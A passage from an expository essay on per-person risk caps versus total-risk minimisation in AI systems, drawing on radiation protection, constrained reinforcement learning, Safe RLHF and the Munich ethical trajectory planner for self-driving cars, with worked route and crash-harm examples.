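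A cap is also harder to divide among several systems that cause the risk together. If ten trucks choose their own routes, a resident's risk depends on all ten, and each truck needs a measure of its own contribution. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the shared cost among agents and across time when it updates their policies, but uses the undivided cost to update the multiplier. Using the undivided cost there is right for the residents, since they are exposed to the total risk.

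### When no policy satisfies everyone

A cap can be so tight that every policy breaks it. In the two-route example, the share of trips on A must be at most $c/40$ to keep A's residents within the cap, and at least $1 - c/6$ to keep B's residents within it. Both conditions can hold only if $c$ is at least $120/23$, or about 5.2 in a million. At that cap, the only acceptable split puts 13% of the trips on A and gives everyone the same risk.

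If the cap is 5 in a million, the designer has to decide what the dispatcher should do instead.

| Fallback | Share of trips on A | Yearly risk to each resident of A | Yearly risk to each resident of B | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all deliveries | No trips | None | None | None from trucks |
| Minimize the largest excess | 13% | 5.2 in a million | 5.2 in a million | 0.00574 |
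| Minimize the sum of all excesses | 17% | 6.7 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.00567 |
| Minimize total risk | All | 40 in a million | None | 0.004 |

Falling back to the total is the worst of these fallbacks for the people the cap was meant to protect. They would face a risk of 40, against a cap of 5, because the cap was missed by 0.2. Minimizing the sum of the excesses is less drastic, but it puts the whole excess on Route A because fewer people live there. The second fallback stays closest to the purpose of a cap.

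Cancelling only some trips can be enough. If the dispatcher cancels about 4% of the trips and keeps 13% of the rest on A, everyone's risk falls to exactly 5 in a million. The system can find this solution only if the designer lets it vary the number of trips and assigns a value to deliveries. Stopping deliveries can itself be dangerous, for instance if the trucks carry chlorine for the town's drinking water. The designer should choose the fallback in advance, and the system should report when it uses it, because an unattainable cap may mean that the risk estimates are wrong.

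The standard training procedure has no such fallback. If no policy meets the caps, the multipliers never stop growing, and the final policy depends on when the engineers stop training. Multipliers that rise without any fall in violations are therefore a warning that the caps may be impossible to meet.

A barely attainable cap can also make a policy harder to learn. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, 2026) calculates how many practice runs a system needs to learn a nearly optimal policy. If small violations are acceptable, learning with limits takes about as many runs as learning without them. If the final policy may not violate a limit at all, the number of runs grows in proportion to $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ measures how much room the limits leave. The safest split of the trips leaves a margin of 4.8 in a million under a cap of 10 and 0.8 in a million under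 a cap of 6. If $\zeta$ is this margin, learning under the tighter cap takes about 37 times as many runs.

### An average can hide one person

Limiting the average risk is much easier than limiting each person's risk separately, because it needs only one multiplier, but it can leave some people with a risk far above the limit. In the two-route example, sending every trip along A gives 100 of the town's 1,100 residents a risk of 40 in a million. The average across all residents is still only 3.6 in a million, well within a cap of 10 in a million on the average.

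A limit on average risk also adds nothing to an objective that already minimizes total risk. The average is the total divided by the number of people, so the same policy minimizes both. If that policy exceeds the limit, every other policy does too.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a chatbot to maximize helpfulness, as scored by a model of human preferences, while a second model scores how harmful each response is. The aim was to keep every response harmless, but that was too difficult to guarantee, so the method limits the expected harm score instead.

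Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose a response counts as safe if its harm score is zero or less, and a model gives two responses that score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. In their experiments, a small Llama model trained with the average limit had an average score of −6.9, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe.

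They fix this by penalizing $\max(C, 0)$ instead of the score $C$, so that a very harmless response can't offset a harmful one. This lowered the share of unsafe responses from 23% to 9%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share fell from 54% to 31%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the scoring model used in training, though the measured share clearly does. Under this stricter rule, every response has to comply, and the theoretical guarantee that the right multipliers exist is likely to fail. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty that only rises, up to a maximum.

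Each limit needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the problem with using only one for limits that apply to situations, and the same problem arises for limits that apply to people. A single multiplier penalizes risk equally everywhere, so the system tends to be too cautious in safe situations and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to set the multiplier for each situation. A similar network could set multipliers for residents from their addresses, though it might also penalize risk to people who merely live near someone over the cap. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) presents algorithms that can handle very large numbers of limits without listing them all. These algorithms only need a way to search the limits, for example for the one that a policy violates most.

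In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) combine average risk, inequality and the worst possible harm into one score for self-driving software, with one limit on that score. Because inequality is included, concentrating risk on a cyclist raises the score, but a low enough average risk can still offset the increase.

### One decision or a whole year

A cap also needs to cover a set period, because small risks that each look acceptable can add up to a large one if the system judges every decision separately. Suppose the fleet makes 4,000 trips a year, and each trip along A adds 0.01 in a million to the risk of every resident there. A cap of 0.01 in a million per trip would allow all 4,000 trips to use A, which would expose each resident to a yearly risk of 40 in a million. A yearly cap of 10 in a million would allow only 1,000 trips along A.

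A yearly cap has the opposite weakness, because it lets good days offset a bad one. The dispatcher could send all 1,000 trips along A in the first three months. This would make no difference for cancer risk under LNT, but it might for a risk that also depends on the time of day, such as driving past a school as classes end. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a robot learns to catch a tumbling object, and a single hard impact could do damage. The training therefore checks the limits at every step. A violation can cut off the robot's future reward, and a more severe violation is more likely to do so, so gentle handling later can't make up for a hard impact.

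The two kinds of cap work together like a dose constraint and a dose limit. To obey a yearly cap, the dispatcher also has to know how much of this year's allowance is left. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to the information the system uses for each decision, so the system can choose a different turn at the same crossroads in December than in January.

### Bad luck and bad estimates

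A limit on expected cost permits bad runs as long as there are enough good ones. In one of the tests in *Saute RL*, a simulated car trained with an ordinary Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of about 17, but one run in ten had a cost above 51. When the car could observe how much of its safety allowance remained, the average fell to 0.2 and even the 99th percentile was zero. Its task score fell by only about 3%, though the loss is not always this small.

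A designer can also limit the worst runs directly, for example by capping the average cost of the worst 5%. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, multipliers can still solve some problems with such limits exactly.

Errors in the risk estimates can also put people over the cap. The dispatcher puts the residents of A exactly at the cap, because that gives the lowest total. If the estimate of their risk is as likely to be too low as too high, there is a 50% chance that their true risk is over the cap. The chance is higher when there are many routes to choose from, because a system that selects for low risk tends to pick routes whose risk it has underestimated.

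A safety margin reduces this chance. Suppose the estimate of 40 in a million has a standard error of 25%. To be 95% sure of keeping to a cap of 10, the dispatcher should plan as if the figure were 56, and send 18% of trips along Route A instead of 25%. By the best estimate of the risks, the margin adds about 0.00015 expected deaths a year, a tenth of what the cap itself adds. As in radiation protection, the total should still use the best estimate, because a cautious figure there would shift trips to Route B for no good reason.

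Training can also be a source of uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and uses a framework that does. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than they need. The variation between their runs suggests that the margin would often have to be large.

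### What equity costs

In the two-route example, the cap of 10 in a million raises expected deaths by 38%. Researchers who plan routes for dangerous goods have studied the same trade-off since the 1980s. The survey *On green routing and scheduling problem* (2012) describes how planners can keep one neighborhood from bearing the risk of every trip.

One group of methods looks for routes that overlap as little as possible and alternates between them. Another minimizes total risk while keeping the difference in risk between any two zones below a threshold. Gopalan and others tested a model of the second kind in 1990 on roads around Albany, New York, and found that they could spread the risk quite evenly by accepting a modest increase in total risk.

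But a limit on differences can allow risks that a cap would rule out. On the two routes, a maximum difference of 5.5 in a million leads to the same split as a cap of 10 in a million. If traffic triples, the dispatcher can still keep the difference within 5.5, but the residents of A then have a risk of 20 in a million and those of B a risk of 15. With a cap of 10, the dispatcher would find that the town can't absorb that much traffic. A limit on differences can also have a perverse effect, because the dispatcher can meet it by raising the risk to the safest zone.

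Drone routing raises the same question. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) estimates how many people are in each part of a metropolitan area, builds a risk map, and uses it to find low-risk flight paths. This is sensible for a single flight, but a company that repeats the search for a thousand flights a day between the same depot and hospital will keep getting the same corridor unless the objective accounts for earlier flights.

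How much can fairness cost at worst? Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis answered this in 2011 for two rules of fair division. They defined the price of fairness as the share of total utility that a group loses by choosing a fair division over the one with the highest total, as *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) explains. Under max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, the price for $n$ people is at most

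$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2},$$

provided that everyone could reach the same maximum utility. Under proportional fairness, which allows a change only if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses, it is at most $1 - (2\sqrt{n}-1)/n$. For two people the bounds are 11% and 9%. For a hundred people they are 96% and 81%, so in a large group fairness can in principle use up nearly everything. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) extends the results to people with different maximum utilities, and gives exact bounds for any number of people.

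These bounds describe the worst case, and Gopalan and others' result suggests that losses on real road networks are much smaller. The bounds also limit only losses of utility, not increases in harm, which have no upper limit. Suppose a million people lived along Route B instead of 1,000. Sending every trip along A would still cause 0.004 expected deaths a year, but a cap of 10 in a million would move three-quarters of the trips to B and raise the figure to 4.5, more than a thousand times as many. Few people would keep the same cap in both towns. The designer could see the difference in the shadow price, since loosening the cap by one in a million would now prevent 0.15 expected deaths a year instead of 0.00005.

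### Limiting the share of people made worse off

Another way to protect individuals, which comes from medicine, is to limit how many people a policy leaves worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formally defined harm by comparing an action's outcome with what would have happened under a different action. They used this definition to choose drug doses from trial data, and found doses that were as effective as the standard method's choices but did much less harm.

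*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) defines the harm rate of a treatment policy as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y(\pi(X)) < Y(0)\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $X$ stands for a patient's characteristics, $\pi(X)$ for the policy's decision, $Y(\pi(X))$ for the outcome that follows from it and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without treatment. The limit α is a share of patients here, not a price. Nathan Kallus and others had earlier called the same quantity the fraction negatively affected.

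Harm to individuals is difficult to measure because nobody ever sees the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may have saved 10% and hurt nobody, or it may have saved 50% and killed 40% who would have lived without it. A trial would look the same in both cases. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an action that is better on average can still have a high harm rate if its effects vary a lot between people.

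More information about the patients narrows the range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the first, survival is 95% with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug kills at most 5% of them. In the second, survival is 25% with the drug and 50% without it. A doctor who treats only the first group raises overall survival to 72.5% and harms at most 2.5% of all patients.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, look for the best change to an existing policy that keeps this worst-case harm below a limit. Under certain conditions, the solution ranks groups of patients by a score and moves them, in that order, directly to the treatment that is best for them. In their reanalysis of a breast cancer trial, counting harm could change which treatments looked worth dropping for which patients.

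A limit on the harm rate protects individuals less than it seems to, because it only limits the share of the population that is harmed. A 5% limit allows a policy that is certain to harm everyone in an identifiable group that makes up 5% of patients. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* points out that a doctor could also meet the limit by ignoring the evidence and treating a random 5% of patients. A per-person cap would rule out the certain harm to the small group.

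The harm rate also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If every truck has always used Route B and a higher risk counts as harm, moving any truck to Route A harms the 100 residents on that route, who make up 9% of the town's 1,100 residents. A harm limit of 5% would therefore keep every truck on Route B, even though that split has the highest total risk. If every truck had always used Route A, the same limit would keep them all there.

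## Self-driving cars: the most developed case

Work on self-driving cars has gone furthest in combining a per-person risk cap with minimizing total risk. These cars distribute risk constantly, not only in the seconds before a crash. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent for choosing a position within a lane. A vehicle between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. A single pass hardly changes anyone's risk, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consented to that transfer of risk.

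Another patent that Goodall discusses, from Google, uses a plain sum. In its example, a car behind a truck could change lanes to get a better view of the traffic light. The car assigns points to each bad outcome and multiplies them by the outcome's probability. Hitting a pedestrian is 100,000 points at a probability of 0.001%, and losing the current camera view is 10 points at 10%, so each adds a penalty of 1. These figures are only examples, but in a sum like this a small loss of information can count as much as a small risk to a pedestrian. Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise faster than the probability of death, which would be a kind of distribution weight.

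### What the guidelines ask for

A German government commission published an ethics code for automated driving in 2017. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), summarizes the code's main demands. Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising. Cars must put people before animals and property, and must not rank people by age or sex, offset one life against another, or sacrifice bystanders.

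The commission nevertheless wants cars to minimize harm. It reconciles the two demands by pointing out that nobody knows who the victims will be when the cars are programmed. Software that minimizes casualties can therefore be justifiable if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. Ex ante contractualists argue similarly.

In 2020 a European Commission expert group added 20 recommendations. Under Recommendation 5, designers should redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. A cyclist suffers much more harm in a collision than a driver does, so an equal chance of collision would leave the cyclist at greater risk. Recommendation 6 calls for shared ethical principles for distributing risk. European Union legislation from August 2022 also forbids fully automated cars from prioritizing their occupants over people outside.

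As Geisslinger restates them, these demands include no figure for how much risk a car may impose on one person. A United Nations framework says only that an automated vehicle must not cause "any non-tolerable risk".

### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned such guidelines into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. The software chooses a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. The thesis version plans two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. The software makes each plan as follows.

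1. Generate many possible trajectories with different speeds and positions in the lane.
2. Estimate the risk that each trajectory poses to every road user the car has detected, including the car's own occupants.
3. Sort the trajectories into four validity levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
4. Keep only the trajectories in the best level that contains any, calculate a cost for each of them, and drive the cheapest.

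Risk here is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a spread of positions around the most likely path. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, which the team estimated from American crash records as the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$, that change is

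$$\frac{|\vec v_A-\vec v_B|}{1+m_A/m_B},$$

where $m$ is mass and $\vec v$ is velocity, so the numerator is the speed at which the two move relative to each other. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg at 50 km/h hits a cyclist of 100 kg who is riding the same way at 20 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 28 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h. The harm formula also has separate settings for people with and without a vehicle around them, but it ignores age and sex.

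The probability of a collision and the harm it would cause both vary along the trajectory. The planner multiplies the two at each moment and uses the highest product as the person's risk, because adding the products together would count the same possible collision many times.

The cap is the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the car follows a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a cap, it overtakes because the time saved outweighs the added risk. With $R_{\max}$ at 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter, even without a programmed rule about overtaking. This result depends on the car planning two seconds ahead. If it planned only one second ahead, it might start to overtake before it could assess the danger.

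### The cost of a trajectory

Among valid trajectories, the car minimizes a cost that combines risk with comfort and progress toward its destination. The risk part is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R,$$

where $n$ is the number of road users and each $w$ is a weight. $J_B$ is the average risk, so it stands for total risk. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. $J_R$ is the sum of everyone's risk times a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for how responsible person $i$ is for the danger.

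This is the formula from Geisslinger's thesis. The preprint repeats $w_B J_B$ as the last term, which would cancel the first term and remove total risk from the objective. The surrounding text describes a responsibility term, so the repetition is evidently a misprint.

With the corrected formula, the terms for total risk and responsibility combine into

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i.$$

If a cyclist runs a red light and gets an $r_i$ of 0.4, their risk counts for 60% of its usual weight in the total. If $r_i$ were not divided by $n$, the weight on person $i$ would be $w_B(1/n - r_i)$, and in a scene with five road users these terms would reward the car for endangering anyone whose $r_i$ was above 0.2.

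A road user can be responsible because they broke traffic rules, drove a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values of $r_i$ to future research.

The equality term can reward raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. The preprint's simulations give all the principles equal weight. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 4 in a million and the car's passengers have none. The average is 2 and the difference is 4, for a sum of 6. If the passengers' risk rises to 3 and the cyclist's stays at 4, the average is 3.5 and the difference is 1, for a sum of 4.5. These two terms alone would therefore favor endangering the passengers without helping the cyclist. This can happen whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. The thesis sets $w_E$ to 0.12 and $w_B$ to 0.53, which avoids the problem.

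### Results from 2,000 scenarios

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others built by hand to be dangerous. The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents in Geisslinger's thesis, before a cap is added. The figures for other road users are the thesis's totals for everyone outside the car, minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

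| What the planner minimizes, besides delay | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists | Harm to other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| The greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
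| Weighted mix of the last three | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the university's AI ethics institute, emphasizes that a selfish planner exposes cyclists and other vulnerable road users to more risk than the mixed one does. The table shows the same pattern, with the mixed planner reducing harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% compared with the selfish planner. But it increases harm to the car's occupants by 6%, and also increases harm to other road users, mostly people in other vehicles, by about a third. Total harm falls by only 2%. The simulations produced few accidents, so small differences could be due to chance.

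Most of the gain for pedestrians and cyclists comes from counting their risk at all. A planner that minimizes only total risk protects them almost as well as a planner with the mixed objective, and causes slightly less harm overall. Minimizing the greatest possible harm works badly by itself because it doesn't account for how likely that harm is.

Geisslinger considers the German commission's condition met. Compared with a planner that ignores risk, the mix reduces harm by 23% for the car's occupants, 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, and 51% for the rest. Every group benefits, but not "to the same extent", so the planner fails the condition if that phrase is meant literally. A literal reading would also conflict with Recommendation 5, under which the most vulnerable people should gain more.

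The simulation can't test the responsibility term, because the other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. This also produces some accidents that real drivers would avoid, such as slowly running into the back of a stationary car.

### What the cap adds

Adding a cap to the mixed planner reduced total harm further, at least up to a point.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
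|---|---|
| No cap | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 12.73 |

In the two-route example, a cap increases total risk, because the dispatcher already minimizes the total without one. The Munich planner optimizes for speed as well as safety, so without a cap it takes some risks to save time. The cap rules out the most dangerous of these risks. The cap hardly changed how the harm was divided between groups.

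Harm rose again under the tightest cap. Geisslinger attributes this to the fixed behavior of the other road users, since a car that slows or stops to stay within the cap may be hit from behind. A real driver would usually brake, so the tightest cap might do better on real roads.

### Compared with radiation protection

As in radiation protection, the planner rejects options above a risk cap and looks for low total risk among the rest. Its weights on risk and delay correspond to α because they determine how much time the car gives up to avoid a given risk. Geisslinger tuned these weights by experiment and then left them fixed. A public survey covered the ethical weights but not these, although the trade-off between safety and speed may matter just as much to a pedestrian.

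The cap resembles a dose constraint more than a dose limit, but it covers a much shorter period than either because it applies to one maneuver by one car. Suppose self-driving cars pass a cyclist 50 times a day on 250 days a year. If every pass carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, the cap in the scooter example, the cyclist's chance of a serious injury is about 1 in 800 a year. At 1 in 100,000, the cap with the best result in simulation, it is about 12%. Most passes would be far safer than the cap allows, but the planner doesn't ensure this. Limiting the cyclist's total risk would require a record of the risk from earlier cars, which the cars don't keep.

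The planner also drops the cap when no trajectory meets it. It then minimizes the risk cost and ignores comfort and progress. This is reasonable in an emergency, because a moving car can't cancel its trip the way a dispatcher can cancel a delivery, and braking may be the most dangerous option. But the planner doesn't limit how often this happens. When Geisslinger tested a cap of 1 in 100,000 on a planner that didn't otherwise account for risk, the risk was above the cap in about 3% of planning steps. A regulator could require cars to record each such step and could investigate cars that exceed the cap often, much as the ICRP wants an investigation when a dose exceeds a constraint.

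According to Geisslinger's thesis, the cap takes all road users into account. The preprint combines the risks of several possible collisions only for the self-driving car, because the car can't detect all the dangers that other people face. A cyclist's risk therefore includes a collision with the self-driving car but not with a truck behind it.

The thesis compares a single risk number for each trajectory with $R_{\max}$ but doesn't specify how to calculate it from the risks to different people. If the number is the highest individual risk, $R_{\max}$ caps each person's risk. If it combines everyone's risk, the cap becomes stricter in a crowd. With 20 people waiting at a bus stop, the car could expose each of them to only about a twentieth of $R_{\max}$, and might have to pass very slowly.

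Geisslinger and colleagues set no value for the cap. They want society to choose it and suggest starting from the risk posed by today's human drivers, though they expect people to demand much more safety from a machine. A regulator would have to specify how to measure risk as well as how much of it to allow, because both choices affect which trajectory is best. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows this by ranking the same trajectories under several measures of risk, such as the expected value and the worst case, and under different thresholds. One combination of the two amounts to accepting any collision probability up to 1 in 1,000.

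### Criticism of the planner

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticized the planner in the journal that had published it. Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly conflict, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

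The worst-off term goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted social institutions to benefit the worst-off members of society. But the planner applies the idea to the worst injury that might happen in the next two seconds. The person facing that injury may be the safest one in the scene if the collision is extremely unlikely, and may be well off in every other way.

The principles can conflict, as Geisslinger's examples show. In one, the choice is between injuring two people for certain, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and giving each a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The certain injuries are better under the worst-off principle, but the gamble has the lower total risk (1.0 against 1.1). In some of the simulated scenarios, the trajectories chosen under different principles were more than 10 meters apart after two seconds.

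Geisslinger treats such conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, since each one alone leads to choices that most people would reject. That is a fair argument for using several principles, but it doesn't justify any particular weights. A weighted sum always produces an answer, even when nobody can explain why the principles should be traded off at those rates.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in, its sensors may show that the maneuver is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what it is about to do. They also claim, mistakenly, that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. The harm formula gives a cyclist a much higher figure than the car that hits them.

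### Balancing risk without a cap

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates each collision risk from both the car's perspective and the other road user's. An "egoistic" version minimizes only the risk from the car's perspective, an "altruistic" version minimizes only the risk from other road users' perspectives, and a "collective" version minimizes the average of the two. All three also weigh risk against travel efficiency.

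They tested these versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% on average. The ranges reflect three assumptions about how well others can predict the car. The altruistic version had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car.

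The collective version also adjusted to how well other drivers could predict it, accelerating into a narrow gap to merge when they could predict it well and slowing down to wait for a larger gap when they couldn't. The researchers chose the levels of uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating what another driver expects are still at an early stage. The other vehicles didn't react to the car in these simulations either.

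This planner includes the kind of optimization used in radiation protection, but not the per-person cap. The reported risk reduction is an average, so some people's risk may have increased. A large enough gain in travel time or in other people's safety could outweigh almost any risk to one cyclist.

Li and Okhrin put one limit on a combined ethical score instead of capping each person's risk. They took the score's formulas from the Munich planner. They trained their driving system on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks for the system trained under their strictest limit and for one trained with no ethical or safety cost.

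| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on the combined ethical score | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Here, taking others' risk into account benefited the car, while in the other two studies it left the car worse off. Li and Okhrin attribute this to traffic being interactive, since keeping a distance protects both sides. The result isn't very firm, because the risk to others under the ethical limit varied by as much as its average, and under the loosest limit the risk to the car was lower with the selfish system.

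Li and Okhrin also had to solve a training problem that any cap on rare dangers would face. Risk is close to zero most of the time, so the system sees few examples of what it should avoid. They made it revisit the dangerous moments more often. In a comparison at the loosest limit, only the version with both this method and a memory of past observations settled within the limit. In one test scene, that version stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a line of oncoming traffic, while the others tried to overtake.

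### How people want road risk shared

To choose the weights for the mixed planner, Geisslinger asked 247 people nine questions about two imaginary people at risk. In one question, the first option gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. The second option gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. Total risk is 0.48 either way. Someone who cares about equality picks the second option, where the risks are 0.28 and 0.20, and someone who wants to avoid the greatest harm picks the first.

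On average, the answers implied a weight of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the greatest harm and 11.7% for equality. For 81% of participants, some mix of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. Most participants were German men in their twenties, and their preferences varied widely. Geisslinger points out that an average of such views is a compromise rather than a consensus.

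In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) ran a larger experiment with a sample meant to represent the German population. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 passed a comprehension test and took part. They saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it left or right. Moving it closer to one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest chance of an accident.

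On average, people moved the car away from the middle, toward the vehicle with fewer passengers. They did much the same when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car, accepting a higher chance of dying to lower the expected number of deaths. This is surprising because in earlier studies, where deaths were certain, people preferred to ride in cars that would always protect them. A small increase in an already small risk may be easier to accept than certain death, and it is easier to be generous in a survey than when buying a car.

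Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant. Since every collision in the experiment was fatal, the cyclist's greater vulnerability can't explain this. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve a bonus because they impose less risk on others, an idea close to the responsibility term in the Munich planner.

In both surveys, people said how they would divide risk between two parties in one situation. They did not say how much risk one person may bear in a year, so their answers could help a designer choose weights but not the cap $R_{\max}$.

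Public opinion can also affect risk before the planner starts. For *What Should AI See?* (2022), Chan, Dardashti and colleagues collected 5,045 judgments about how serious it is for a car to mistake one kind of thing for another. For example, the car's camera software might assign a 60% probability to empty street and 40% to a dog. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as braking for nothing, the software should assume a dog. People answering as passengers gave significantly different judgments from people answering as road users outside the car. These differences affect how reliably the software would detect nearby pedestrians, and the planner can't apply a risk cap to a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

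### What crash averages leave out

Companies that run driverless cars have real crash records as well as simulations. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, including separate figures for crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists. Like a breakdown of a collective dose, these separate figures show who bears the risk, so they would reveal a car that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians.

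But each of these groups is still very large. Suppose driverless cars reduce the number of injured pedestrians in a city from 100 a year to 40. Injuries might have fallen from 90 to 20 in most of the city but risen from 10 to 20 in the few streets around the depot, where the cars pass all day. The published figure would be a 60% improvement, although the risk to people in those streets had doubled. Goodall describes a similar danger. If cars keep farther from heavy vehicles because these do more damage in a crash, smaller and cheaper cars could have a disproportionate share of the crashes, and their owners may have lower incomes.

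Crash records also can't show whether each person's risk stays under a cap. If 500 people live on a street and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury per year, there will be one injury every 20 years on average. At twice the risk, there would be one every 10 years. Nobody could tell the two apart from a few years of data. An operator would have to estimate each resident's risk from how often, how fast and how closely its cars pass, much as nuclear plant operators calculate the radiation dose to a hypothetical neighbor.

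## What carries over to other AI systems, and what is missing

Estimating a resident's risk from passing cars is possible because a car does mainly one kind of harm, and its sensors measure the speeds and distances that this harm depends on. Other AI systems also affect who bears a risk, for example by ranking patients or answering someone in distress, but their operators have no such measurements.

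No published work appears to apply the whole radiation protection system, including summed doses, individual caps and dose records, to an AI system's decisions, so any such transfer is a reconstruction. Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection*, describe the reverse, the use of machine learning within radiation protection. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) is about people who work near the Large Hadron Collider, but it describes the combination of optimization and caps much as an AI designer might, as a search for the best way to do a job without exposing any worker to an unacceptable dose.

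AI governance researchers still often borrow from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from wartime secrecy to domestic safety rules. Critics of such analogies object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology while AI has uses everywhere, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that an analogy can supply useful concepts or warn of failed policies even when the two technologies are not closely similar.

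This defense works for the vocabulary of radiation protection. A designer can use the distinction between a limit and a constraint without assuming that AI harm behaves like radiation harm. The defense is not enough to justify the arithmetic, because adding up exposures gives the right answer only if the two kinds of harm are alike in the relevant ways.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a similar problem with safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI researchers adopt the term without the methods behind it. Many AI safety cases rest on tests shortly before release, whereas an aircraft engine counts as safe because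 of decisions engineers made throughout its development.

The calculations in radiation protection depend on a common unit of harm, a known relation between exposure and harm, a way to measure each person's exposure, a record of that exposure across time and sources, and someone with the authority to set the limit. A medical triage system has some of these, and a chatbot has fewer.

### A unit of harm

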